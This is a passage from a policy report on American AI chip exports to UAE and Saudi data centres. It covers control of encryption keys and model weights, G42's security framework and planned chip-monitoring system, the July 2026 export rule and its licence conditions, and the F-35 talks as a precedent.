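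| Power and cooling | Host supplies the power. The landlord probably runs the cooling. | Host supplies the power. G42 or Humain runs the cooling. |
| Network links | Probably local telecom companies outside the site and the American operator inside. Unknown for Stargate UAE. | Probably local telecom companies outside the site and the Gulf company inside |
| Physical entry | American operator at the door of the hall. Probably the landlord at the outer gate. | Gulf company |
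| Staff and visas | American operator chooses its staff, and the host grants visas. Unknown who vets the landlord's technicians. | Gulf company chooses its staff, and the host grants visas |
| Chips | American operator in Microsoft's case. Probably Oracle, at least in part, at Stargate UAE. | G42 or Humain |
| Software and accounts | American operator | Gulf company, though a customer may control the machines it rents |
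| Encryption keys | Probably the American operator. Unknown for Stargate UAE. | Probably the Gulf company. Unknown whether American customers keep their own. |
| Weights | American operator or AI lab | Gulf company for models it runs itself. Unknown for customers' models. |
| Courts and police | Host, though American courts can also give orders to the operator | Host. Washington's influence comes mainly from export rules. |

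Some of the Saudi projects don't fit well in either column. At the xAI site, for example, the two companies could split almost any of the middle layers.

### Why keys and accounts matter most

An encryption key is a long secret number that a computer uses to scramble and unscramble data. If an operator encrypts its model weights in storage, a person who takes the storage device can't read them without the key. The operator can keep the keys in another country and release them only to machines that pass an automatic check. If it loses trust in the site, it can stop releasing them.

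The system has to decrypt the weights for authorised work, so a person whose account has enough privileges may be able to read them without ever seeing the encryption key. Careful operators therefore give such privileges to very few people, require a second person to approve sensitive actions, and store the records of those actions elsewhere.

American operation protects a model's weights better than it protects anything else, because the host may own the building, the cables and even the chips without being able to read the model. In principle, the weights can be just as safe in a Gulf-owned hall if the American customer keeps its own encryption keys and controls the software on the machines it rents. An AI lab that puts its model in one of Humain's halls should care more about those terms than about who owns the servers.

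Encryption keys protect the weights only partly, because the weights still have to be usable on the chips while the model runs. Newer Nvidia chips can reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted until it reaches the processor, but only if the operator sets this up correctly. Keys also don't prevent misuse by a customer with a valid account, and they do little to stop someone from running a different model on a stolen chip.

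G42 says it encrypts the computing side of its data centres to FIPS 140-2, an American government standard, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The standard covers how well the encryption equipment is built and tested, but not whether G42 or the model's owner should hold the keys.

### Pressure and seizure

A host government can use its ordinary powers to delay visas, withhold permits or interrupt a data centre's electricity. Its courts can order a company to hand over information, and its police can question employees. Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could use any of these powers without saying that it wanted a model's weights.

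Employees are probably the most exposed to pressure from the hosts. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, including nearly 100 engineers. They live under Emirati law, and some may have families there. An operator can protect both its staff and its models by ensuring that nobody in the country can release the weights alone, because pressuring any one person would then achieve little. It is unknown whether Microsoft does this.

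Commercial pressure is gentler and harder to notice. Chavez warns that American companies might make concessions on governance or human rights to keep their access to Gulf money and customers. A company planning to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE would think carefully before refusing a government request there. It might, for example, agree to looser customer checks without handing over a key.

Where chips are concerned, a host would do the most damage by seizing them outright. Chavez argues that the host's sovereignty over physical assets may ultimately override American influence, whatever the original contracts intended. If the American operator cut off the keys in time, the government would have working chips but no usable copy of the operator's models. It could still run other models on the chips, including the many whose weights are free to download.

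A host that seized a data centre would lose American maintenance, software support and future chips, and would alarm other foreign investors. This gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia strong reasons not to seize one, and neither has threatened to. But the deterrent could weaken as the halls fill up, because a state with 35,000 chips on its soil needs the next shipment badly, while one with two million can manage without it for a while. Newer chips would eventually make the seized ones uncompetitive, though this could take several years.

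The hosts also face a risk in US-operated halls, because Washington could order the American company to stop serving local customers, leaving the host with an expensive building it could not use for AI. Humain's Tareq Amin had a similar risk in mind when he praised open models as insurance against geopolitics.

American law can also reach the data in these halls, because the Cloud Act of 2018 requires American technology companies to hand over customer data for criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. Semafor reports that the UAE saw this law and similar Chinese ones as a threat to its control over its own data, and traces G42's secure systems to that concern. So some of what reassures Washington about American operators also makes the hosts want an alternative.

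### G42 wants to own the chips too

After the October 2025 licences reportedly left G42 out, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had the protocols to safely house, and also own, the world's most advanced chips. Semafor called the licences a setback for the UAE's ambition to own and export AI products. They would have been a success if the country had wanted only to host American operators.

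G42 based its claim on how it runs its own halls. It told Semafor that it keeps the computing systems physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so that an attacker who gets into one cannot easily reach the other. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the data centres. It also monitors activity in real time, including changes in computing use that might mean a customer is training a dangerously capable model.

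These measures are sensible, and some match what a careful American operator would do. But in a Gulf-owned hall, G42 both applies the rules and earns money from the customers. Semafor also noted that G42's protocols already met industry standards, which left G42 few improvements to offer.

In November 2025 Brad Smith of Microsoft called his company's licence a "first step" and said that "the day should come when G42 gets its own license applications approved", according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). G42 received its approval later that month. Smith knows G42's controls better than most outsiders, but he also sits on its board.

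G42's licence exemption under the July 2026 rule is temporary. According to Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026), G42 and Core42 will lose it after 270 days unless they become American companies. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* describes the condition more loosely, saying that the exemption expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. If Global Sanctions is right, G42 can keep its licence-free access to chips only by giving up the Emirati ownership that made the chips valuable to Abu Dhabi.

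## What oversight have Gulf-owned data centres accepted?

G42 has agreed to a good deal of oversight. It has built security controls that both governments praise and promised a monitoring system to show American officials who is using its chips. But nobody has published the controls in full, the monitoring system may not be running yet, and the export rule that lets G42 buy chips without a licence requires neither. Humain appears to have disclosed far less, but it still needs licences, so the Commerce Department can attach conditions to its purchases.

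### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls its controls for American chips the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). In February 2026 it listed the main parts as limits on who can enter the halls and log in to the machines, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and "segregation mechanisms" that keep use of the chips controlled. It said the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that the American standards agency publishes for federal computer systems. The catalogue has more than a thousand entries, and each organisation chooses among them according to how much damage a breach would do. G42 did not say which ones it chose, so outsiders know roughly what the controls cover but not how strict they are.

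A G42 spokesperson told Semafor in October 2025 that the company had built its framework "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". The data centres reportedly contain only hardware from Western countries, to avoid Chinese back doors. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so "Western" presumably refers to where the suppliers are based.

Most of the known measures protect the machines and the files on them. To control who uses the machines, G42 relies on identity checks and monitoring how much computing each customer uses. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so G42 could notice it without reading the customer's data. But the chips' activity alone wouldn't show what the model was for, or whether the customer was a front for another company.

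Ambassador Al Otaiba has promised regular audits, but the public accounts of the RTE don't name the auditors or give results. The Commerce Department also hasn't published what its November 2025 licence required G42 to report, or how often.

For example, an earlier licence for Microsoft's facility in the UAE required the company to restrict access by people from countries under American arms embargoes and by anyone on a BIS blacklist, according to Verdict. G42's ban on Chinese nationals working in its data centres would help it meet a similar condition.

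It is unclear who approved the RTE. When G42 received its chip authorisation, it described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. This could mean that the department approved it, or only that someone judged it to comply with the department's guidelines. Three months later G42 said it had developed the RTE "in close coordination with, and under the guidance of," both governments. American officials presumably thought the controls good enough for 35,000 chips, since they authorised the sale, but they might not think them good enough for several hundred thousand.

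### What the two governments have endorsed

The strongest official endorsement came from a working group on the US-UAE AI agreement, which first met on March 26, 2026. Jacob Helberg of the State Department and Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the Emirati investment minister, chaired it. Officials from the US Departments of Commerce, Energy, War and the Treasury also took part. The State Department issued the resulting statement (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

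According to the full text on UAE Preferred, a site that promotes Emirati investment, the RTE is "already operational" and both governments regard it as "a gold-standard framework for managing sensitive technologies". A G42 spokesperson had called the company's security measures "gold-standard" five months earlier, so the governments were repeating the company's label. They did not mention any inspection or test that the RTE had passed.

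The statement credits G42 with efforts to "enhance" the RTE "in line with jointly agreed security and governance requirements". So the two governments have agreed on some requirements, and in March G42 was still improving its controls to meet them. Publishing even a summary of those requirements would help outsiders more than another endorsement.

The UAE's continued access to chips depends on "demonstrable security compliance", but the statement does not define that phrase or specify who would judge compliance and what would happen if G42 fell short. The Emirati side wanted closer alignment with American standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". These aims could conflict. For example, if an American auditor asked to see what an Emirati ministry was running on G42's chips, the UAE could refuse on grounds of sovereignty, and the US government could treat the refusal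 as a failure to comply.

### What the common operating picture would show

G42 announced its common operating picture (COP) on February 23, 2026. The name is a military term for a single display that several commands share. G42 said it would provide "continuous, verifiable visibility" into where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The company said it would also open "structured engagement channels" with regulators.

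The system must first prove where the chips are. G42 has not published a design, but engineers know how to do this. A chip can hold a secret key that never leaves it. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. A correct reply proves that this particular chip is switched on and connected.

The delay before the reply also limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. The delay would easily show whether a chip was in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen, but not which of two neighbouring halls it was in.

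G42 also plans "cryptographic mechanisms to track compute utilization", including "token-level tracking", but it does not define "token". The word could mean a fragment of text that an AI model reads or writes. Counting these would show how heavily each customer used a model. In computer security, a token can also be a digital pass that identifies a user, and checking these would link each job to an account. In either case, the system could sign its records so that nobody could alter them later without detection.

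End-user verification would then connect the accounts to real companies. Suppose an Emirati bank rented 500 chips for a week. An American official might see the bank's name, where the chips were and how heavily it was using them. If the bank suddenly used 20,000 chips, the official could ask it to explain the increase.

*White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, by Combs, reports that Helberg told Congress the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was improperly accessing clusters that G42 used and owned. This is too optimistic, for several reasons.

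A verified customer may be acting for someone else. A Chinese company could rent chips through a subsidiary in a third country, or through a legitimate customer that resells its computing time. The monitoring would show an approved customer and ordinary activity. To detect this, someone would have to investigate who owned the customer and who was paying it.

The system would also do little to protect model weights. Copying them uses storage and a network connection, but hardly any of the computing that the COP would track. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The RTE's access controls might stop an employee from making the copy, but the chip-tracking records probably wouldn't reveal the theft.

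The announcement doesn't specify who collects the data. If American officials can query the chips directly, G42 would find it hard to hide that a chip had gone missing, but if G42 collects the records and passes on a selection, officials still have to trust G42. The announcement also doesn't mention any power for American officials to stop a job they dislike, so a suspicious customer might keep using the chips while they tried to persuade G42 to act.

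### Is it running?

In February G42 announced only its "intent to develop and implement" the framework. The next day Helberg told Congress that G42 had "agreed to build" the system, which he called a "pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis". A month later the working group wrote that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" a COP, and promised further talks about the details.

By July 1 an Emirati official was describing the COP as already working. Jawaher Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026) that it "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over American chips in the UAE, and cited it as an example of trust in practice. She may be right, because the first chips had arrived in May and G42 could have connected them to an early version. But her article doesn't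 give a launch date or name an American official who has used the system. Until someone in the American government confirms that it works, the COP is best treated as a pilot.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country's group largely determines which goods its buyers can receive without an individual licence. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of two groups that restrict exports because of concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. It put the UAE in group A:5, which Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) describes as one of the least restrictive.

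This move alone would have let almost any buyer in the UAE get AI chips without a licence. BIS prevented that by keeping the licence requirement for chips and exempting a list of approved recipients, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. Some of these recipients may also use the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception, which covers certain military, space and energy goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | STA exception? | Expiry |
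|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives further notice |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including other state-owned ones | No | No | Not applicable |

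Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the promise to MGX appears only in the introduction to the rule, not in the regulation. MGX therefore still needs a licence for each transaction, and BIS could attach conditions.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient may buy. BIS described the change as consistent with the May 2025 agreement between the two governments, but the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, the RTE and the COP are all absent from the rule. BIS wrote that it wanted to "facilitate secure access by trusted entities", yet it did not require those entities to keep any particular security measures.

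Neither the RTE nor the COP would automatically apply if the Emirati military bought chips and put them on its own base. The RTE is G42's framework, and Helberg described the COP as covering clusters that G42 uses and owns. The military would have no commercial customers on its base, which removes one risk, and it has long experience of guarding American weapons. But Washington would have less information about the military's chips than G42 has promised to provide about its own.

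The exemption applies only when the "ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the approved list. This probably doesn't strictly limit G42's customers, because American export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a customer who rents a chip over the internet never receives it. If customers counted as end users, G42 could rent its licence-free chips only to government agencies and the eight American companies, which would defeat the purpose of owning a cloud business.

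Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Pentagon, which normally helps to review export licences. BIS will consider each applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but Latham & Watkins note that the rule does not specify what an applicant must submit.

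BIS, which handles tens of thousands of licence applications, expected the changes to reduce applications by about 50 a year, across all kinds of goods, and to save $950 in costs. Some of those 50 would have been for very large shipments of chips, and each would have given BIS a chance to set conditions.

### Do the licence conditions survive?

Just Security argues that under the rule, G42 can now buy chips, build data centres and host the most advanced models without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had imposed on earlier shipments. It says the limits on remote Chinese access to Emirati data centres have also ended, because the department had imposed them through licences that no longer apply. It found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in return.

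Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's interim chief executive, rejected some of the criticism soon after the rule appeared, describing commentary on the change as "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). In his favour, G42 built the RTE itself and could keep running it without a licence, and it said in response to the rule that it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards". The rule also explicitly keeps the general American restrictions on forbidden users and uses.

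The first argument shows that G42 might keep its controls, but not that it has to. A licence condition is a legal duty, and breaking it can bring fines and the loss of future chips. A company can weaken a voluntary safeguard without breaking the law, and perhaps without telling anyone. G42 may have made binding promises to the American government in an unpublished agreement, and it has separate duties to Microsoft under their 2024 contract, but the July rule contains no such duties.

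The critics are right that new chips no longer come with licence conditions. According to Just Security, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips before the rule changed, so most of the chips it hopes to own will arrive without a licence if the exemption lasts.

Chips that arrived earlier have probably lost their licence conditions too. An older provision of the export regulations, section 750.7, releases exporters and foreign buyers from those conditions once the same items no longer need a licence. The July rule makes no exception for chips already in the UAE. It is unclear whether the old conditions would return if G42's exemption expired in April 2027.

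The second argument is better, though the remaining restrictions are narrower than a licence condition could be. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the July rule still requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company operates in the UAE. Exporters also need a licence if they know that someone will use the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese party, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

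This left a large gap. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rented 5,000 chips from G42 to train a shopping assistant. G42 would own the chips, so nobody would be exporting them to a Chinese company, and the model would have no military purpose. Under the rules in force in July, the exporter would probably not have needed a licence. A condition on G42's own licence could have banned Chinese customers.

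BIS narrowed that gap in November 2026 with a rule on remote access. Whether the rule applies depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies, whatever they use it for. If G42 supplied enough to them, its American suppliers would presumably have to apply for licences again.

Just Security's warning about remote access was largely correct in August but is less so now. The new rule still depends on what the exporter knows when it ships. G42 could, for example, buy chips for Emirati customers and take on a Chinese customer a year later. The exporter might not have known this would happen, and if it did, that would be difficult to prove. Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter at least cannot ignore obvious warning signs.

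BIS also has to enforce these rules. It has an export control officer in the UAE, but its chief has said that the agency's enforcement side is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Licence conditions can ease this problem by requiring a company to submit regular reports. Without those reports, BIS has to find out about violations in some other way. The July rule removed this source of information before G42 had finished building the COP, which could replace some of the lost reporting if it works.

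The restrictions kept in July and the November rule, as BIS has described it, cover who receives and uses chips but do little to protect model weights. A licence condition could require G42 to encrypt a customer's model, vet technicians or report a break-in within a day. For a lab that stores its model in a G42 data centre, the loss of such conditions is more serious than the dispute over Chinese customers, and the lab will have to write its own protections into its contract.

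G42 nevertheless has a strong reason to behave well for now. It may have to apply for new approval by April 6, 2027, and BIS would then review its record. Morgan Lewis expects the controls that Emirati companies built for earlier licences to shape what Washington asks of others in the region. The deadline therefore works somewhat like a condition, but it is vague and would disappear if BIS made the exemption permanent.

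### Humain still needs licences

Humain received its November 2025 authorisation on the same general security and reporting terms as G42, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Little else is public about the oversight Humain has accepted, apart from its promise not to buy from Huawei. It doesn't appear to have published anything like the RTE or offered American officials a monitoring system like the COP.

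Outsiders have even less information for assessing Humain than for assessing G42, but Humain's security isn't necessarily worse. The Commerce Department may have given both companies identical conditions, and Humain may talk about them less.

Because Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule, the conditions on Humain remain in force, and the company needs further approval for most of the chips in its plan with Nvidia. Each time Humain applies, the Commerce Department can tighten the terms or refuse. Washington therefore has more legal power over Humain than over G42, although G42 has described its controls in more detail.

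Just Security doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel is sustainable, and expects those two countries to seek the same treatment. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington extends such treatment to other Gulf states. Saudi Arabia could then get a list of approved companies that includes Humain. Washington would have more leverage to ask for an equivalent of the RTE before granting that status than afterwards.

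### Would American owners change G42?

The April deadline has led G42 to consider majority American ownership, a much bigger concession. Emirati officials reportedly promised Washington that G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in which the options included an American majority shareholder and a new company established in the United States, according to TNW.

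G42 had not made a final decision at that point. Its representative declined to discuss confidential talks and said the company was focused on long-term growth. Besides Microsoft, G42's investors include the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund.

The rule doesn't strictly force G42 to sell. According to its introduction, G42 and Core42 "will need to apply for authorization" to keep their status if they fail to become American companies by April 6, 2027. The binding text sets the expiry date but doesn't mention American ownership. So G42 could stay Emirati and ask BIS for new approval, or go back to buying chips under licence. Becoming American would presumably be safer for a company planning several years of construction.

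Morgan Lewis also notes that the rule never defines "become US companies". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the phrase to mean having headquarters in the United States, which is different from having American shareholders. G42 could open a head office in Texas while Abu Dhabi kept most of the shares, or it could sell 51 percent to Americans and remain an Emirati company under Emirati law.

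The choice affects how far American law would reach. Under the export rules, a company organised in the United States is a "U.S. person", and so are its foreign branches. A U.S. person may need a licence to provide services that help train a model for Chinese military intelligence. An Emirati company doesn't become a U.S. person just because Americans buy its shares. A separate Emirati subsidiary of an American parent might not be one either, so G42 could satisfy the rule while this restriction didn't apply to the company that runs the data halls.

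An American parent company would still give Washington more legal power. American courts could order the parent to produce records it controls, and prosecutors could charge its executives. The Cloud Act, which already worried the UAE, could require the company to hand over customer data held in Abu Dhabi, so the Emirati government might well move its most sensitive data elsewhere before any sale.

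Majority ownership would matter most if the new owner took control. It could then appoint most of the board, replace the chief executive and pay for an independent audit of the RTE. A company that already runs data centres, such as Microsoft, would know what to check. A group of financial investors with small stakes might leave everything to the existing managers. The new owner's control could also be limited if the UAE kept special voting rights or Sheikh Tahnoon remained chairman.

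If G42 were sold to American owners, its machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, within reach of the Emirati police and run by largely the same staff. Someone would still have to check customers and decide who holds the encryption keys. Emirati government agencies on the approved list could keep buying chips without a licence.

TNW argues that American ownership appeals to G42 because it is the only arrangement that "does not need renewing". Ownership would have no expiry date, but BIS could still take G42 off the list by issuing another rule. Abu Dhabi would find it much harder to buy the company back than BIS would to issue that rule.

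## What have the Gulf states refused to promise, or left unpromised?

There is no public record of the UAE or Saudi Arabia refusing a specific safeguard for AI chips or model weights. The clearest refusal on the public record concerns fighter jets. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks to buy American F-35s after objecting to American limits on how it could use them. Many safeguards for chips and model weights are still missing, but for most of them there is no public sign that the US government ever asked.

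A commitment can be missing from the public record for several reasons. The state may have refused it, or Washington may have asked for it and not got it. The state may have made it in private. Or critics may want a commitment that no American official seems to have requested. A refusal shows that the state values something more than the technology on offer. If Washington never asked, the gap results from American choices at least as much as Emirati or Saudi ones.

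### The F-35 talks

The first Trump administration promised the UAE a chance to buy F-35s when the country agreed to normalise relations with Israel in August 2020. The UAE signed a $23 billion agreement in January 2021 for 50 of the jets, up to 18 armed drones, and munitions. President Biden took office that month and put the sale under review.

Bloomberg's *Biden Prods UAE to Dump Huawei, Sowing Doubts on Key F-35 Sale* reported in mid-2021 that one of the American conditions was the removal of Huawei equipment from Emirati telecom networks within four years, before the first jets were due to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The F-35's main advantage is that it is hard to detect by radar, and the Washington Institute reported American warnings that a dense Huawei-controlled 5G network near its bases could track the aircraft. Bloomberg's sources also worried that China could use the network to spy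 on pilots and contractors. That worry also applies to data centres, whose technicians carry phones.

Emirati officials answered that they would need more than four years, and a replacement that cost no more. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the UAE president's special envoy to China and head of the Mubadala fund, said that any alternative had to compete on both technology and price. The UAE was bargaining rather than refusing, but it did not accept the deadline. Its state telecom company, e&, was still signing new agreements with Huawei in 2024.

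The American and Emirati governments also disagreed about what they had already settled. Several people told Bloomberg that the Trump administration had at first persuaded the Emiratis to replace Huawei and block any Chinese plans for military bases in the region. The Emiratis then insisted on more ambiguous language in the final agreement, and within months they and Biden's officials interpreted it differently. The unpublished AI agreements could lead to similar disputes.

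On December 14, 2021, the UAE suspended talks with the United States on F-35 jets. Reuters' *UAE told the U.S. it will suspend talks on F-35 jets* (2021) quotes an Emirati official who gave the reasons as "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis". In Associated Press' *UAE suspends talks on $23B weapons deal with US* (2021), Emirati officials blamed American restrictions on how and where the UAE could use the jets, which they called a violation of sovereignty. A person briefed on the negotiations told Reuters that the two sides had also argued for months over how much of the F-35's technology the Emiratis could use.

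Washington did not change its position in public. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, told reporters that American requirements on the use of its weapons were "universal, non-negotiable, and not specific to the UAE". But some American concerns were specific to the UAE. Before joining or being nominated to the Biden administration, Dana Stroul and Barbara Leaf had written that the sale should take account of how the UAE used military force and American weapons. The UAE had intervened in Yemen and Libya, sometimes against American wishes.

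The official Emirati statement didn't mention China, so it is harder to say how far Huawei caused the breakdown. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) reported that Emirati officials were balking at American demands to limit the UAE's relations with China. When CNN asked Mira Resnick, a State Department official, whether the UAE must choose between Huawei and the jet, she spoke of "the choices they can make now" to be part of the programme (Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi, *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal in sign of growing frustration*). Huawei was clearly one of the obstacles, but the documented refusal concerns limits on using the jets.

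American officials suspected that the suspension was a negotiating tactic, a person told the Associated Press. The letter announcing it came from a fairly low-level Emirati official, and the embassy said talks might reopen. But the UAE has stuck to its position for longer than a tactic would normally last. In September 2024, after a report that the UAE would resume talks if Trump won the election, a senior Emirati official said it did not expect to resume them whoever won, according to Reuters' *UAE does not plan to re-open F-35 fighter jet talks with US* (2024). The official said the considerations of 2021 "underpin our ongoing position", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's article of the same title. In October 2026 the UAE joined France in developing an improved version of the French Rafale fighter, according to Aviation Week's *France, UAE Sign Common Strategy On Rafale F5 Development* (2026).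 This makes an F-35 purchase less urgent, though it doesn't rule one out.

The UAE rejected limits on jets but accepted audits and monitoring for chips. One likely reason is that the chip controls mostly restrict a company and its customers, whereas the F-35 terms would have restricted the armed forces in a war. Another is that France sells good fighters, while no one outside the United States and its suppliers can deliver comparable AI chips in the numbers G42 wants. So Washington probably has more bargaining power over chips than it had over jets. But the F-35 talks suggest that the UAE would object if Washington tried to limit what the Emirati military did with its own chips.

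Saudi Arabia may soon provide a comparison, because Trump agreed in November 2025 to sell it F-35s too. The conditions on their use are not public.

### A Chinese port project, and a narrower kind of concession

The UAE did give way on another Chinese project at about the same time. American officials believed that China was building a military facility at a port in Abu Dhabi, a few miles from an air base that hosts American forces. Anwar Gargash, diplomatic adviser to the Emirati leadership, confirmed in December 2021 that his country had stopped the work. He denied that the site was military but said it would be "foolish" to ignore the concerns of a major ally.

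The Washington Institute was more cautious, writing that Abu Dhabi "claimed to stop work" and that the project's status remained sensitive. It saw the handling of G42 as a model for such problems, because American officials had raised specific concerns about one company with the Emiratis, who then changed that company's Chinese ties. Gargash's account of the port fits this pattern. The UAE has been more willing to drop a particular Chinese project than to accept a general rule about China, which suggests that Washington would do better to ask for specific safeguards than for declarations of loyalty.

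### The congressional staff who did not meet G42

The cancelled meetings of July 2024 are the closest thing to a documented refusal on AI itself. Republican and Democratic staff of the House Select Committee on China wanted to meet with G42 and Emirati officials to discuss transfers of Nvidia chips. The committee's spokesperson told Alper that Ambassador Al Otaiba had stopped the meetings, while the embassy blamed a miscommunication.

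The subject was very sensitive. Days earlier, the committee's chairman had co-signed the letter asking for an intelligence assessment before Microsoft's investment in G42 moved to a second phase, in which G42 would receive export-restricted chips and model weights. The ambassador reportedly cited that letter when he intervened. If he did, the miscommunication explains at most part of what happened, because the embassy's complaint of short notice could explain a postponement but not an objection to a letter.

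The spokesperson, however, was anonymous, had been briefed on the cancellations, and spoke for a committee that already distrusted the deal. The spokesperson called the episode a "UAE refusal to meet with congressional staff", but the embassy did not accept that description. The episode therefore counts as an unmet request from Washington rather than a refusal. The cancellations also backfired, since the spokesperson said they had deepened the committee's concerns and told Reuters to expect more oversight from Congress.

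G42 at first referred questions to the Emirati government. Two weeks later it said it would work with its partners "to comply with the highest global standards" in AI, according to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Collaborates with U.S. Partners to Meet Global AI Standards* (2024). That promise is too general for anyone to check. The referral may reveal more, because a company that leaves press questions to its government would probably let the government decide about inspections too.

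The UAE did give CSIS researchers a tour three months later. But a tour is not oversight if the host chooses the guests and the buildings they see. Congress cannot compel access to a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, so its staff would need a standing invitation, which neither state has publicly offered.

Saudi officials did meet the delegation, and the spokesperson said they hoped to get permission to import chips. This counts only slightly in Saudi Arabia's favour, because Humain did not yet exist, the kingdom had few advanced chips to inspect, and a meeting requires very little of a government.

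### Has either state chosen between the United States and China?

Emirati officials used to say openly that they would not take sides. In December 2021 Gargash said he feared a "new Cold War", which would hurt a small state unable to influence it. The following year he said, "The UAE has no interest in choosing sides between great powers," according to The Washington Institute, and described a "multilayer approach" to the country's partnerships.

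UAE officials told CSIS in 2024 that the country meant to separate from China only in AI. Ambassador Al Otaiba's statement in May 2026, "We are not hedging", sounds like a broader commitment. The UAE had just fought beside the United States against Iran, and the change of tone may well be sincere. But the UAE has not announced a general break with China. If it still means to separate only in AI, the ambassador's statement is true of AI chips but too strong for the country as a whole.

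The UAE has strong economic reasons to keep the choice narrow. China is its largest trading partner, and their non-oil trade passed $70 billion in 2022. The Emirati foreign ministry says about 60 percent of Chinese trade with the Middle East and North Africa passes through the UAE. A full break with China would damage the ports and trading businesses that Dubai especially depends on. There is no public sign that Washington has asked for one, and such a request would be odd, since the United States itself trades heavily with China.

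Saudi officials have been more consistent, mainly because they never claimed to have chosen between the United States and China. At a press conference in Riyadh with the American secretary of state in June 2023, the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, rejected the idea that relations with Washington and Beijing were a zero-sum game. The kingdom's 2025 defence agreement calls the United States its "primary strategic partner", which does not rule out others. Humain's Tareq Amin applied much the same policy to AI when he spoke of becoming a "Switzerland" for open models.

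The promises of G42 and Humain don't fill this gap, because they don't bind any other state company or agency. The gap has mattered more in the UAE since July 2026, when the government itself became able to receive advanced chips without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. A ministry could install those chips in a building with Huawei network equipment without breaking any published Emirati promise.

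Just Security judged that summer that the UAE "appears to have made no new security commitments" in return for the rule and had offered "no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia". That seems right about the public record. The main exception, which the article notes, is the reported promise to make G42 an American company. The judgement covers only new commitments, not those that G42 and the UAE had made earlier, and the UAE may have made concessions privately. It also doesn't show that the UAE refused anything. BIS justified the rule by the UAE's past conduct and investments, so American officials may have asked for nothing more.

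### The San Francisco Declaration

The UAE has since made one further security commitment. On November 15, 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration, a new text from the American-led Pax Silica group (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The United States, Qatar and seven other governments also signed.

The San Francisco Declaration is more specific than the original Pax Silica declaration. Its signatories agree to work together to protect sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a serious military or intelligence advantage. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they also call for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control". The weights of an advanced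 AI model would fit that description of sensitive technologies well. Digital infrastructure falls under a separate heading.

The declaration does not name China and leaves open how governments would carry it out, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. That group could, for instance, agree that a host must report a suspected theft of model weights within a day. Until it agrees on a rule like this, the UAE has accepted the declaration's aim without taking on any specific duty.

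Saudi Arabia did not sign this text, but that isn't evidence of a refusal, because only ten governments signed it and Pax Silica had about 25 members by August. It is also unclear whether the United States invited Saudi Arabia.

### Commitments that exist but remain unpublished

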